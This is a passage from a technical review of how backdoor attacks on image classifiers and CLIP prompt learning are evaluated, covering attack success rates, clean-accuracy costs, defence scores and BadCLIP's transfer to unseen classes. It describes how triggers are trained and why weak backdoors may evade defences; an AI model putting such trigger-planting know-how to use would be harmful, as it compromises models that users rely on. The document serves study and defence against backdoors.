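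The correction also magnifies small measurement errors. With a floor of 96%, an error of one point in the ASR changes the corrected score by 25 points. For automobiles and trucks, Eggen and colleagues give the floor as 91%, plus or minus six points. Across that range, an ASR of 95% gives corrected scores from +67% (with a floor of 85%) to −67% (with a floor of 97%). When floors are this high, it is better to report the two rates and say that the experiment cannot measure the backdoor.

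The formula also assumes that the backdoored model repeats the clean model's errors, but it may not. Suppose a clean model sends 100 of 1,000 triggered images to the target and a backdoored model sends 900. The formula gives 800 out of 900, or 89%. But if only 50 of the original 100 are among those 900, the backdoor has redirected 850 of the 900 images that the clean model didn't send to the target, or 94%. A tester who has both models' answers can count these images directly.

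A corrected score can also be negative. One of Shen and colleagues' triggers had a floor of 57.6% on CIFAR-10 and an ASR of zero, which gives a corrected score of −136%. Rounding this up to zero would hide that the attack had the opposite of its intended effect.

Finally, the correction measures only what the tampering contributed, so raw ASR is the right measure of how much danger the user is in. If a trigger fools the clean model 96% of the time, the user has a serious problem whether or not there is a backdoor.

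### What the attack costs in accuracy

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy mean little without each other. A classifier that assigns every image to the attacker's target class has an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy is only 33% if there are three classes of equal size. A defence can also easily lower the ASR by ruining the model. When Abad and colleagues tried a range of defences on ImageNet, all but one either left the ASR high or cut clean accuracy to almost nothing. Yet in their survey, about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences were reported with an ASR, while only 48% and 39% were reported with a clean accuracy.

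Reporting the pair is enough when one model is better on both numbers. Yan and colleagues, for instance, compared ways of removing backdoors from a CIFAR-10 classifier and averaged the results over nine attacks:

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.95% | 87.31% |
| fine-tuning | 90.57% | 14.31% |
| fine-pruning | 91.85% | 30.63% |
| DHBE | 94.27% | 1.59% |

DHBE leaves clean accuracy higher and attack success lower than fine-tuning or fine-pruning does, so it is the better choice however the two measures are weighed. The choice between fine-tuning and fine-pruning depends on the weighting, because fine-tuning removes more of the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy more.

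Judging an attack also requires knowing what the accuracy would have been without it. The usual measure is the clean model's accuracy minus the backdoored model's, which *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) defines as the clean accuracy drop. The two models must differ only in the attack, or the comparison can mislead. For example, Bai and colleagues' results show an unlikely eight-point gain on aircraft, probably because the baseline was low.

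Descriptions of the drop in clean accuracy tend to be generous. Eggen and colleagues call it minimal across all their datasets. For most of their vision transformers it is one percentage point or less, but one of their ResNet classifiers falls from 93% to 84% on tissue images. They assume that a customer pays a provider to train the model. That customer has no clean model for comparison, so they may not notice even a large drop and might accept 84% as the best available accuracy.

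A tester can also handle the trade-off with an accuracy budget, by deciding how much clean accuracy the model may lose and reporting the ASR within that limit. Eggen and colleagues set the limit at 5% when they tried to disable their own backdoors. They pruned the network until clean accuracy had fallen by that much, and in separate tests they clipped extreme weights or added random noise within the same limit. For one pair of tissue classes, clipping lowered a ResNet's ASR from 88% to 35%, while pruning raised it to 99%. The comparison is fair because both treatments had the same accuracy limit.

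The limit on lost clean accuracy is a judgement about how much loss makes a model useless, and a different limit could change the ranking of attacks. In few-shot adaptation, a single limit for seen classes would let an attack ruin accuracy on unseen classes without exceeding it. Separate limits for seen and unseen classes would prevent this.

### Curves instead of single points

Most attacks and defences have a setting that trades accuracy against ASR, so a single result shows the trade-off at only one value of that setting. Yan and colleagues varied the learning rate of several removal methods from 0.002 to 0.02 and plotted clean accuracy against ASR for each run. They used five random subsets of 2,000 clean images and five of 500, and fitted a curve through the points. Low learning rates left the backdoor working, while high ones removed it along with much of the accuracy. Removing the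 backdoor lowered accuracy by about seven points with 2,000 images and about 15 with 500.

Such curves allow a fairer comparison than a table, where one method may have a well-chosen setting and another a poor one. But a real defender can't use them to pick a setting. Yan and colleagues point out that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so they see the accuracy falling but can't tell when to stop.

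For attacks that tamper with training data, the natural setting to vary is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark of attacks and defences, covers five rates from 0.1% to 10%. Results from Shen and colleagues show why one rate is not enough. With half of the training data poisoned, one attack had an ASR of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.4% on STL10, another dataset with ten classes. With 1% poisoned, its ASR was 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 56.2% on STL10, so the gap between the datasets grew from 2.2 to 38.5 percentage points.

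Part of the explanation may be that 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, while 1% of STL10 is only 50. The numbers are smaller still in few-shot adaptation, where one poisoned image among EuroSAT's 80 is a rate of 1.25%. Researchers in this setting should report the number of poisoned images as well as the rate.

It also helps to start the curve at a poisoning rate of zero, as Abad and colleagues did in their experiments on defences. A model trained without poison shows the clean accuracy and the ASR floor under the same conditions as the other runs, so the reader can see how far the attack raises ASR above that floor. The poisoning rate does little to constrain an attacker who controls the whole adaptation, so the number of shots or the strength of the trigger would be a more informative axis in that case.

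### Merging the two numbers into one

A benchmark with hundreds of attack-defence pairs needs some way to rank them. *BackdoorBench* provides two scores for this, both of which describe a defence by comparing the model before and after it. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}})+1}{2}$$

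Each $\Delta$ is the value before the defence minus the value after it, so a positive number means a fall. DER runs from 0 to 1, but a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report an average DER of 0.93 for their detection method and 0.83 for the next best. If accuracy is the same, that 0.10 difference corresponds to 20 percentage points of ASR.

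Suppose a backdoored model has a clean accuracy of 90% and an ASR of 98%, and two defences produce two different models from it:

| | Clean accuracy | ASR | Fall in accuracy | Fall in ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 28% | 0 points | 70 points | 0.85 |
| Model B | 70% | 8% | 20 points | 90 points | 0.85 |

DER ranks Models A and B as equal. Model A is as accurate as ever on ordinary pictures, but the trigger works on it more than a quarter of the time. The trigger works much less often on Model B, which makes three times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures.

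Whether Model A or Model B is preferable depends on how common triggers are and how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose each model sees 10,000 pictures, ten of which carry the trigger. Model A will make about 999 ordinary mistakes and let through 2.8 attacks on average, while Model B will make 2,997 mistakes and let through 0.8. Choosing B prevents two attacks but adds 1,998 mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if an attack is at least 999 times as harmful as a mistake. A is clearly better for a phone app that names flowers. B might be better for a lock on a laboratory door, although a lock that turns away so many authorised people may not stay in use for long. DER gives a point of accuracy and a point of ASR the same weight, so it rates the two models as equally good for both uses.

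The second score, the robust improvement rate (RIR), addresses something DER ignores. A triggered image that no longer goes to the target class may still go to a wrong class. *BackdoorBench* therefore measures robust accuracy (R-Acc), the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class, and puts its improvement in place of the fall in ASR:

$$\text{RIR}=\frac{\max(0,-\Delta_{\text{R-Acc}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}})+1}{2}$$

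If robust accuracy rises from 2% to 66% in Model A and to 62% in Model B, their RIRs are 0.82 and 0.70, so RIR favours A. It would also favour A for the laboratory door, where a wrong answer that keeps the intruder out is satisfactory. The extra information in RIR is useful, especially with many classes, because in the *BackdoorBench* results the share of triggered images classified as neither the target nor the true class was larger on datasets with more classes. But RIR trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy at the same fixed rate that DER uses for clean accuracy and attack success, and it is easy to construct two models that tie on it.

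The floor also affects both scores. Against Shen and colleagues' attack with an ASR of 53.0%, a perfect defence would lower the ASR only to the clean model's 50.2%. Its DER would be about 0.51, barely higher than with no defence, because there was almost no backdoor to remove. Dey and Islam's audit would get a high DER of 0.85 for dogs and cats, even though the model still classifies 24% of triggered dogs as cats. The audit also raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points, but this doesn't increase its DER, because the formula counts only losses in accuracy.

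A score like this is tolerable as a way of sorting a long table, provided the table shows the ASR and the clean accuracy too. It is a poor basis for choosing a model. (The harmonic mean in few-shot papers merges seen and unseen results, so it involves a different trade-off.)

### What the attacker and the defender want

*BackdoorBench* plots ASR on the horizontal axis and clean accuracy on the vertical axis, with the attacker's ideal in the top right corner and the defender's in the top left. Both want high accuracy, but the defender benefits from every additional correct answer, while the attacker needs only enough accuracy for the victim to accept the model and has no reason to give up any ASR for more.

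An attacker does not always need a high ASR. An intruder who gets five attempts at an automated gate, each with an independent 28% chance of success, has an 81% chance of getting in. At 8% per attempt, the chance is still 34%. A low ASR protects the defender only where attempts are rare or a failed attempt raises an alarm.

An attacker may even prefer a lower ASR. According to *Low-ASR Backdoors*, researchers have mostly designed and tested defences on attacks with strong, consistent effects. A weaker backdoor might escape these defences, yet an evaluation that ranks attacks by ASR would put it near the bottom.

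The attacker's and customer's interests diverge further when there are both seen and unseen classes. A customer who checks a prompt before accepting it will probably test the classes they supplied examples for, so the attacker has a strong reason to preserve accuracy on those seen classes and much less reason to preserve it on classes the customer adds later. A loss of accuracy on unseen classes may not stop the attack, but it still hurts the customer.

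## Does a backdoor work on images of classes the attacker never used?

The BadCLIP attack almost always works on images of classes the attacker never used. Bai and colleagues planted backdoors using examples from half the classes in each dataset. The trigger then made the model classify 99.5% of test images from those classes as the target class, and 99.0% of images from the other half. When Jindal and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026, it worked on 96.7% of images from the unseen half. Some other triggers carried over much less well, and one worked on fewer than 14% of images from unseen aircraft classes. The reason BadCLIP carries over is less clear, because the experiment behind the usual explanation changed several things at once.

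### How BadCLIP learns its trigger

The BadCLIP trigger is a faint pattern of noise, the same for every picture. It changes each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. Training adjusts this pattern together with the small network that computes a context for each image. It minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log p_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

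Here $\delta$ is the trigger, $\epsilon$ is the limit on its strength, $t$ is the target class, $y$ is the true class, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to a class. The left-hand loss is small when the model assigns triggered pictures to the target class with high probability, and the right-hand loss is small when it does the same for clean pictures and their true classes. A probability of 95% gives a loss of about 0.05, and 5% gives about 3. The two losses have equal weight.

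This sum uses only images and class names from the seen half of the classes, so training does not reward the trigger for working on unseen classes.

Bai and colleagues expected a trigger to be more powerful if it changed the text vectors as well as the image vector, so they used image-conditioned prompts. If the target is "annual crop" and someone adds the trigger to a satellite picture of a river, the attack succeeds when the altered text vector for "annual crop" is the one closest to the altered image vector.

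### Results with 16 examples per class, and with fewer

Across 11 datasets, BadCLIP's attack success rate averaged 99.52% on seen classes and 99.02% on unseen classes, for which the attacker had no examples. Its lowest rates on unseen classes were 96.9% for textures and 97.7% for satellite images. On pets, the trigger worked slightly better on unseen breeds than on seen ones.

Clean accuracy averaged 79.55% on seen classes, about one point below the published figure for clean CoCoOp, and 69.86% on unseen classes, about two points below. Two thirds of the loss on unseen classes comes from pets, where Bai and colleagues report 84.03%. Jindal and colleagues got 92.74% with the same attack. The lower figure is an average of three runs, so a single bad run could explain it. If two runs had reached 92.7%, a third at 67% would have brought the average down to 84%. With the higher figure for pets,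 the average accuracy on unseen classes would be 70.7%, one point below clean CoCoOp.

The attack also works with fewer examples. Bai and colleagues varied the number on three datasets and reported the harmonic mean of the ASRs on seen and unseen classes:

| Dataset | Images used at 1 shot | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 50 | 88.3% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
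| StanfordCars | 98 | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| UCF101 | about 50 | 94.8% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The ASRs on seen and unseen classes aren't reported separately, but their harmonic mean $H$ sets a lower limit for each. For a given $H$, the unseen ASR is lowest when the seen ASR is 100%, and it then equals $H/(2-H)$. At one shot, the ASR on unseen classes was therefore at least 79% on Caltech101, 90% on UCF101 and 96% on StanfordCars.

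The total number of images may matter more than the number per class. StanfordCars has about twice as many classes as the other two datasets, so its one-shot attack used about twice as many images, and it was the most successful. The 16-shot attack on EuroSAT used only 80 images but still reached a 97.7% success rate on unseen classes. Bai and colleagues did not try a one-shot attack on EuroSAT, which would have used just five images.

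With very few examples, the attacker's main problem is low clean accuracy. With one example per class, the backdoored model had a lower combined accuracy than plain CLIP on all three datasets (91.1% against 95.4% on Caltech101, for example). A customer who compared the two would have no reason to use the adapted model. The backdoored model needed eight examples per class to beat plain CLIP on all three datasets.

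### The 2026 re-evaluation

Jindal and colleagues ran BadCLIP once on each of ten datasets, along with three older attacks that they adapted to image-conditioned prompts. Blended mixes a visible pattern of random noise into the image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and SIBA makes faint changes to about 3% of the pixels. The researchers also built a variant of BadCLIP that responds only to the exact trigger, by training the model to classify images correctly when they carry a slightly altered trigger.

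| Model | ACC, seen | ACC, unseen | ASR, seen | ASR, unseen | Fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.2% | 70.3% | not measured | not measured | – |
| BadCLIP | 81.7% | 68.9% | 99.0% | 96.7% | 2.3 points |
| Blended | 81.7% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 2.1 points |
| WaNet | 82.1% | 66.6% | 92.5% | 81.6% | 10.9 points |
| SIBA | 75.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 52.2% | 14.1 points |
| BadCLIP, exact trigger only | 81.6% | 69.3% | 64.1% | 48.0% | 16.1 points |

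The main result holds up well. On the same ten datasets, Bai and colleagues' average for unseen classes was 98.9%, about two points higher than the new figure. But the share of unseen images on which the trigger fails tripled, from about 1% to 3%. The lowest success rates were 90.2% on textures, 91.7% on aircraft and 94.0% on pets. With one run per dataset, some of the difference between the two averages may be chance.

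The attacks with larger falls had two problems. On ImageNet, SIBA's backdoor was weak even on seen classes, where it reached only 19.9%, so its 14.0% on unseen classes is little evidence about transfer. In three other cases, the model learned a backdoor that worked much better on the attacker's classes than on the others. SIBA fell from 57.9% to 13.4% on aircraft, WaNet from 86.8% to 44.4% on satellite images, and the exact-trigger variant of BadCLIP from 93.0% to 35.0% on aircraft.

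Jindal and colleagues attribute SIBA's low ASR to how few pixels it alters, which gives the context network only a weak signal. This plausibly explains SIBA's poor results on seen classes, but not why it lost 44 points on unseen aircraft and fewer than two on unseen flowers.

Their main table pools the four attacks (without the exact-trigger variant) and gives a mean and standard deviation for each dataset. For aircraft, the mean ASR falls from 89.01% on seen classes to 69.76% on unseen ones. For ImageNet, it falls only from 78.84% to 75.31%, but the standard deviation is about 40 points for both seen and unseen classes. This is the spread among four different attacks, so it doesn't show how much BadCLIP would vary between runs. SIBA accounts for nearly all of the spread on ImageNet. Without it, the mean for unseen classes rises to 95.8% and the standard deviation drops from 41 points to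 5. On aircraft, the mean without SIBA still falls from 99.4% on seen classes to 88.6% on unseen ones, mostly because of WaNet.

The averages in the main table cover only the four backdoored models, although the caption describes them as "averaged across 4 attack types and clean models". Clean models have no ASR, and all 20 average accuracies match those calculated from the separate results for the four attacks. For textures, the backdoored models have an average clean accuracy of 71.10% on seen classes, exactly the figure in the table. Including the clean model would raise it to 72.00%.

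In the pooled figures, ASR fell most on satellite images and aircraft, by 19 points each. This fits the idea that a backdoor carries over less reliably on subjects that CLIP handles badly. But textures are also hard for CLIP, and ASR on them fell by less than six points.

### Fixed prompts and image-conditioned prompts

Bai and colleagues credit the image-conditioned prompts for BadCLIP's success on unseen classes. As evidence, they repeated the attack with fixed prompts, so that the trigger could change the image vector but not the text vectors. The averages over 11 datasets were:

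| Prompts | ACC, seen | ASR, seen | ACC, unseen | ASR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 76.19% | 95.31% | 62.73% | 2.21% |
| Image-conditioned | 79.55% | 99.52% | 69.86% | 99.02% |

The fixed prompts produced a strong backdoor on seen classes and practically none on unseen ones. On images of unseen classes, the model chose the target less often than it would have by guessing at random. Random guessing among the unseen class names and the target's name would choose the target about 3.4% of the time, averaged over these datasets.

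This figure is surprisingly low, because the trigger was trained to push pictures of many different seen classes toward the target and might be expected to have some effect on pictures of other classes too. One possible reason is that all class names share the same context. Training separates the target's name from the other seen names, but never from the unseen ones. A context that brings "annual crop" closer to triggered pictures might also bring "pasture" or "river" closer, and one of those names might then match better. This is only a guess, since Bai and colleagues don't report which classes the triggered pictures went to.

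A mistake in the test, such as mixing up the class numbers of the two halves, could also produce a figure near chance. This seems unlikely, since Bai and colleagues say that the other settings were the same and that the image-conditioned prompts scored 99%. But much of the explanation depends on this one figure, and it would be easy to check.

They also separated the trigger's effect on the image vector from its effect on the text vector. They computed the image vector from a picture with or without the trigger, and the target's text vector from a prompt based on the picture with or without the trigger. For each of the four combinations, they measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The similarity was highest on average when both vectors came from the triggered picture, so the text effect adds to the image effect.

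However, this test measures only the similarity to the target class, while the model's answer also depends on the other classes. If the trigger raises the similarity to "annual crop" from 0.24 to 0.28 but also raises the similarity to "river" from 0.27 to 0.31, the model will still answer "river". The test could also have measured the attack success rate for each of the same four combinations. Pairing the triggered image vector with text vectors from the clean picture would have shown how often the trigger's effect on the image vector is enough by itself to make the model answer with the target class.

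Jindal and colleagues provide some independent support for this explanation. They gave a backdoored model pictures from outside its task and plotted the results. The image vectors with and without the trigger largely overlapped, but the contexts computed from the triggered pictures formed one tight cluster. In a clean model, small changes to the picture barely moved the text vectors. The backdoored network seems to produce nearly the same context whenever the trigger is present, whatever the picture shows, which would explain why the true class hardly matters.

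### Is image-conditioning really the cause?

The comparison between the two kinds of prompt doesn't isolate the effect of image-conditioning. Fixed prompts have far fewer trainable parameters than the network behind image-conditioned prompts, which seems to have made it harder to meet both of the attacker's goals, even on seen classes. On those classes, the clean accuracy of the backdoored fixed prompts was 6.5 points below that of clean CoOp, while the backdoored image-conditioned prompts lost only about one point compared with clean CoCoOp. Each version also learned its own trigger.

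A better control would keep the network but feed it random noise instead of the image vector. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning* found that this change made clean CoCoOp more accurate. The backdoor might not work with this change, because a network fed noise cannot detect a trigger. But if a backdoor trained this way still worked on unseen classes, the network's size or training would explain this better than image-conditioning.

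In the re-evaluation, the weaker attacks (WaNet, SIBA and the exact-trigger variant) all used image-conditioned prompts but still lost more than ten points on unseen classes. Image-conditioned prompts therefore don't guarantee that a backdoor will carry over. The trigger also has to produce a signal that the network can detect in unfamiliar images.

There is also some evidence from federated prompt tuning that a backdoor can reach new classes without image-conditioning. In *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), malicious participants learned a trigger together with fixed prompts, using six examples per class. In one set of experiments, every participant had examples of all classes. In another, each participant had a separate group of classes, so the malicious participants learned the trigger without examples of many of the test classes.

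With a vision transformer as the image encoder, the average attack success rate over eight datasets was 83% when everyone had all the classes and 88% when the classes were divided. Rates on individual datasets ranged from 68% on pets to 99.5% on satellite images. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the average fell from 85% to 81%, and the rate on pets fell from 63% to 32%.

These tests include the attackers' own classes, but those classes alone can't explain the high rates. Zhang and colleagues made at most 40% of participants malicious, and the transformer's overall ASR was about 95% on aircraft, flowers and human actions. Even if the malicious participants had 40% of the classes and the trigger always worked on them, an overall ASR of 95% would require a rate of about 92% on the remaining classes.

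In the federated experiment, honest participants supplied examples of the classes that the attackers lacked, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the 2.21% that Bai and colleagues found. Training on those examples had already taught the prompt to separate the names of these classes from the target's. In Bai and colleagues' test, nobody supplied examples of the unseen classes. Zhang and colleagues also allowed twice as much noise in the trigger. Their results suggest that a trigger can work on pictures the attacker never had, even with fixed prompts, as long as someone else has adapted the model to those classes. The results do not show what happens when a user adds entirely new class names.

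Other follow-up work extends the attack without repeating this comparison. Hanif, Agro and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanWave*, used prompt learning to plant backdoors in audio-language models. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, adapted BadCLIP to federated learning, with a quarter of the participants malicious and eight examples per class. The ASR ranged from 16% on pets to 94% on aircraft, a much wider range than when one attacker controls all the training. The ASR rose with the number of examples, as in Bai and colleagues' tests. Each dataset has a single ASR, so these results don't show whether the backdoor was weaker on unseen classes.

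### Would the trigger fool a clean model?

If BadCLIP's trigger also fooled a clean model, the trigger alone could explain the attack's success on unseen classes, without a backdoor. Bai and colleagues never tested the trigger on a clean model, and neither their results nor those of Jindal and colleagues include this baseline ASR.

There are good reasons to want one. Because the image encoder stays frozen, a triggered picture has exactly the same image vector in a clean model as in the backdoored one. Any push toward the target in that vector will be present in both. And the push does seem to be similar across datasets. Khan, Chandio and Anwar trained a small classifier to tell triggered from clean pictures using only image vectors from Caltech101, and it was more than 90% accurate on five other datasets. (This is compatible with the overlap that Jindal and colleagues saw in their plot, since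 a shift can be small but consistent.)

The order of training is another reason for concern. Before the main stage, Bai and colleagues optimise the trigger while leaving the context network randomly initialised. There is no backdoor yet, so this stage optimises the noise to send images to the target class without one. They don't report how well the trigger works at the end of this stage. Skipping the stage lowered the final ASR on unseen classes only from 99.0% to 98.4%, so the attack doesn't depend on it. However, the main stage also optimises the trigger, so it could still produce noise that works without a backdoor.

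Other results suggest that the backdoor causes most of the attack's success on unseen classes. The best evidence is the Blended attack, whose trigger is unoptimised random noise. A clean model has no obvious reason to classify images with this noise as the target class, yet Blended averaged a 97.7% success rate on unseen classes. Heavy noise might bias a clean model toward one class, but that class would have to be the attacker's target in nearly all ten datasets to explain such a high average.

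BadCLIP also needs very little noise. When Bai and colleagues varied the noise limit, the ASR stopped improving at about 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit. It would be much harder to find a single pattern that fools a clean model on almost every image at that strength than at the usual limit.

Jindal and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they searched for hidden triggers. They looked for a pattern, within BadCLIP's usual noise limit, that would make a model classify images as the backdoored models' target class. The best pattern they found worked 7.5% of the time on a clean Caltech101 model and 94.7% of the time on the BadCLIP model. For one of the other classes, the search on the clean model reached about 34%, so the choice of target can make a large difference.

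These figures probably understate what an attacker could do to a clean model. The search took only 32 steps and used pictures from outside the task, while BadCLIP's trigger is trained for much longer on pictures from the task's dataset. Jindal and colleagues used an older search method, with no limit on how visible the pattern could be, and found one that fooled the same clean model 99.6% of the time. The floor for BadCLIP's own trigger is therefore probably well below 99%, but it could be anywhere from a few per cent to a third or more, and it may differ between seen and unseen classes.

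## What does the harmonic mean of seen and unseen results show and hide?

The harmonic mean, H, merges a result on seen classes, $a$, with the same kind of result on unseen classes, $b$:

$$H=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean (H) is high only when the seen and unseen results are both high, so it shows whether a model or an attack works on both groups of classes. It doesn't show which group has the weaker result, and papers differ in how they average H over datasets. In prompt learning, H also comes from tests in which the images have already been sorted into seen and unseen classes.

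Bai and colleagues calculate H separately for clean accuracy and ASR, whereas some scores for defences combine the two. For BadCLIP, they report an average H of 73.95% for accuracy and 99.26% for ASR.

### How H treats an uneven result

The attack with fixed prompts had an ASR of 95.31% on seen classes and 2.21% on unseen ones. The ordinary mean of the two is 48.76%, which could mislead readers into thinking the backdoor works about half the time on any class. By the formula above, H is 4.32%.

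If $m$ is the ordinary mean and $d$ is half the gap between the two results, the formula becomes

$$H=m-\frac{d^2}{m}$$

The harmonic mean falls below the ordinary mean by an amount that grows with the square of the gap between seen and unseen results. The difference is only a quarter of a point for clean CoCoOp, with accuracies of 80.47% on seen classes and 71.69% on unseen ones. It is 1.3 points for CoOp, with 82.69% and 63.22%, and 44 points for the fixed-prompt attack.

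The harmonic mean (H) is pulled toward the lower of the seen and unseen results. This is useful for accuracy, since users worry about the classes where the model does badly, but for attack success rate (ASR) it helps the attacker by hiding an attack that works well on only one set of classes. The fixed-prompt model has an H of only 4%, yet a customer who uses it only on the classes it was adapted to faces a trigger that works 95% of the time.

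The problem would be worse in a comparison of defences. Suppose one defence leaves an ASR of 95% on seen classes and 2% on unseen ones, while another leaves 4% on both. H is 3.9% for the first and 4.0% for the second, so a ranking by lowest H would favour the defence that hardly protects the seen classes over the one that protects both. The higher of the two ASRs is a better measure of the danger to users, as is an H calculated from the shares of attacks that fail. For the fixed-prompt attack, those shares are 4.69% and 97.79%, which give an H of 9%, and a low H calculated this way correctly indicates poor protection.

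### Averaging before or after

Bai and colleagues calculate H for each of the 11 datasets and average the results. For their summary in the CoCoOp paper, Zhou and colleagues average the accuracies first and calculate H once. Both papers print the same accuracies for the three clean methods, so the order of averaging explains the whole difference between their H values. The table adds BadCLIP's H of averages and the ordinary means. Neither paper prints these values, so they are calculated here from the published averages.

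| Model | Mean of the 11 H values | H of the two average accuracies | Ordinary mean of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.59% | 71.70% | 71.78% |
| CoOp | 70.83% | 71.66% | 72.96% |
| CoCoOp | 75.44% | 75.83% | 76.08% |
| BadCLIP | 73.95% | 74.39% | 74.71% |

Plain CLIP scores 0.76 points higher than CoOp in one column, 0.04 higher in the next, and 1.18 lower in the last. The backdoor's effect, measured as the gap between CoCoOp and BadCLIP, is 1.5 points by Bai and colleagues' method and 1.4 by the other. But subtracting BadCLIP's 73.95% in one paper from CoCoOp's 75.83% in the other would give 1.9 points.

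The mean of the H values from each dataset is never higher than the H computed from the average accuracies, because averaging the accuracies first lets opposite imbalances cancel. Suppose a method scores 90% on seen classes and 50% on unseen classes in one dataset, and 50% and 90% in another. H is about 64% in each, so the mean H is also about 64%. The average accuracy is 70% on both seen and unseen classes, so the H computed from these averages is 70%, which hides the imbalance in each dataset.

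*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) found the same ambiguity in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Some researchers compute F1 for each class and average the results, while others average precision and recall over classes first and then take the harmonic mean. Both call the result macro F1, but the two scores can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and can rank classifiers differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the harmonic mean of averages cannot be broken down into contributions from single classes.

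The same algebra applies to datasets in place of classes. Computing H from accuracies averaged across datasets multiplies CoOp's accuracy on seen flowers by its accuracy on unseen satellite images, although these come from two separately trained prompts that nobody would use together. Averaging each dataset's H seems better here, since a reader can trace the result back to each dataset.

Readers can also use the gap between the two versions to infer something about results that a paper leaves out. For the fixed-prompt attack, Bai and colleagues report a mean H over datasets of 3.81%, while the H calculated from the average ASRs is 4.32%. A mean that low requires at least one dataset where the unseen ASR was 16% or more of the seen ASR. If the seen ASR on that dataset was close to the average, the unseen ASR was about 15% or more. The dataset is likely to be EuroSAT, because random guessing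 among its five unseen class names and the target would pick the target 17% of the time. Much of the 2.21% average unseen ASR may therefore come from random guessing on one small dataset.

None of these differences of a point or less should decide which method is better. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoOp*, trained CoOp again with five random seeds and a longer context, and it came out 1.3 points ahead of plain CLIP on the mean of the H values. (Despite the surnames, this is a different team from the one behind CoOp and CoCoOp.)

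### One bad dataset among eleven

On the pets dataset, BadCLIP's accuracy on unseen breeds is 84.03%, compared with 97.69% for clean CoCoOp, so it misclassifies them about seven times as often. Its accuracy on seen breeds is only 1.3 points lower, so the harmonic mean (H) falls by 7.75 points, from 96.43% to 88.68%. In an average over 11 datasets, this drop accounts for only 0.7 points.

BadCLIP's average loss in H of 1.5 points describes most of the individual datasets poorly. Its H is more than five points below CoCoOp's on pets, satellite images and textures, more than five points above it on aircraft, and within 1.4 points of it on the other seven datasets. Without aircraft, the average loss would be 2.2 points.

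BadCLIP's five-point gain in H on aircraft is hard to trust. Across the five clean CoCoOp models that Zhi Zhou and colleagues trained, H on aircraft averaged 27.87% with a standard deviation of 11.36 points, more than twice the gain. On pets the standard deviation was only 0.76 points, so ordinary variation among clean models wouldn't explain BadCLIP's loss of nearly eight points, though backdoored models may vary more.

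### Images do not arrive sorted

The usual test gives seen and unseen classes separate lists of names, so a model can't mistake a river, which is unseen, for a highway, which is seen. Zhi Zhou and colleagues object that a real user doesn't know in advance which group a picture belongs to. They trained on seen classes as usual but tested on both groups together, with all the names on one list, and reported overall accuracy alongside H.

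The two scores mostly rose and fell together. Some exceptions follow, each compared with plain CLIP. SHIP is a prompt-learning method that adds a generator of artificial image features.

| Dataset | Method | Change in H | Change in accuracy with all names on one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | SHIP | +1.51 | −1.25 |
| StanfordCars | SHIP | +0.96 | −0.72 |
| SUN397 | SHIP | +0.31 | −2.15 |
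| FGVCAircraft | CoOp | −0.87 | +0.86 |

Zhi Zhou and colleagues emphasize these reversals, but most are small. On aircraft, both changes are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The reversal on cars is more convincing because both changes exceed the standard deviation.

Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenworldAUC*, make the point with a proof instead. For any model, they show, one can construct another that does worse on mixed images and has exactly the same H. The idea is easy to follow with a satellite picture of an annual crop and some invented similarities:

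| Name | Half | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| annual crop | seen | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| forest | seen | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| permanent crop | unseen | 0.25 | 0.28 |

When the models can choose only from the seen class names, both answer "annual crop" and get the same credit. When all the class names are on the list, Model B answers "permanent crop" instead. Even if this happened with every picture in the seen half, H would not change.

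Something close to this happens with real models. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, plain CLIP and a method called LoCoOp have nearly the same average H, 71.55% and 71.44%, but LoCoOp is much better at distinguishing seen classes from unseen ones.

### A score for mixed images

Hua and colleagues want a score that tests whether the model can tell seen from unseen images, tests whether it then finds the right class, and doesn't depend on how many images come from each half. This is how they rate the existing scores and their own:

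| Score | Telling seen from unseen | Finding the right class | Unaffected by the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | no | yes | yes |
| Overall accuracy | partly | yes | no |
| AUROC | yes | no | yes |
| OpenworldAUC | yes | yes | yes |

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of seen and unseen images because the larger group counts for more. If a model is right on 90% of seen images and 50% of unseen ones, its overall accuracy is 83% when seen images are five times as common as unseen ones, and 57% when unseen images are five times as common. AUROC is the chance that a random seen image gets a higher "seen" score than a random unseen image. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and the class the model picks doesn't affect it.

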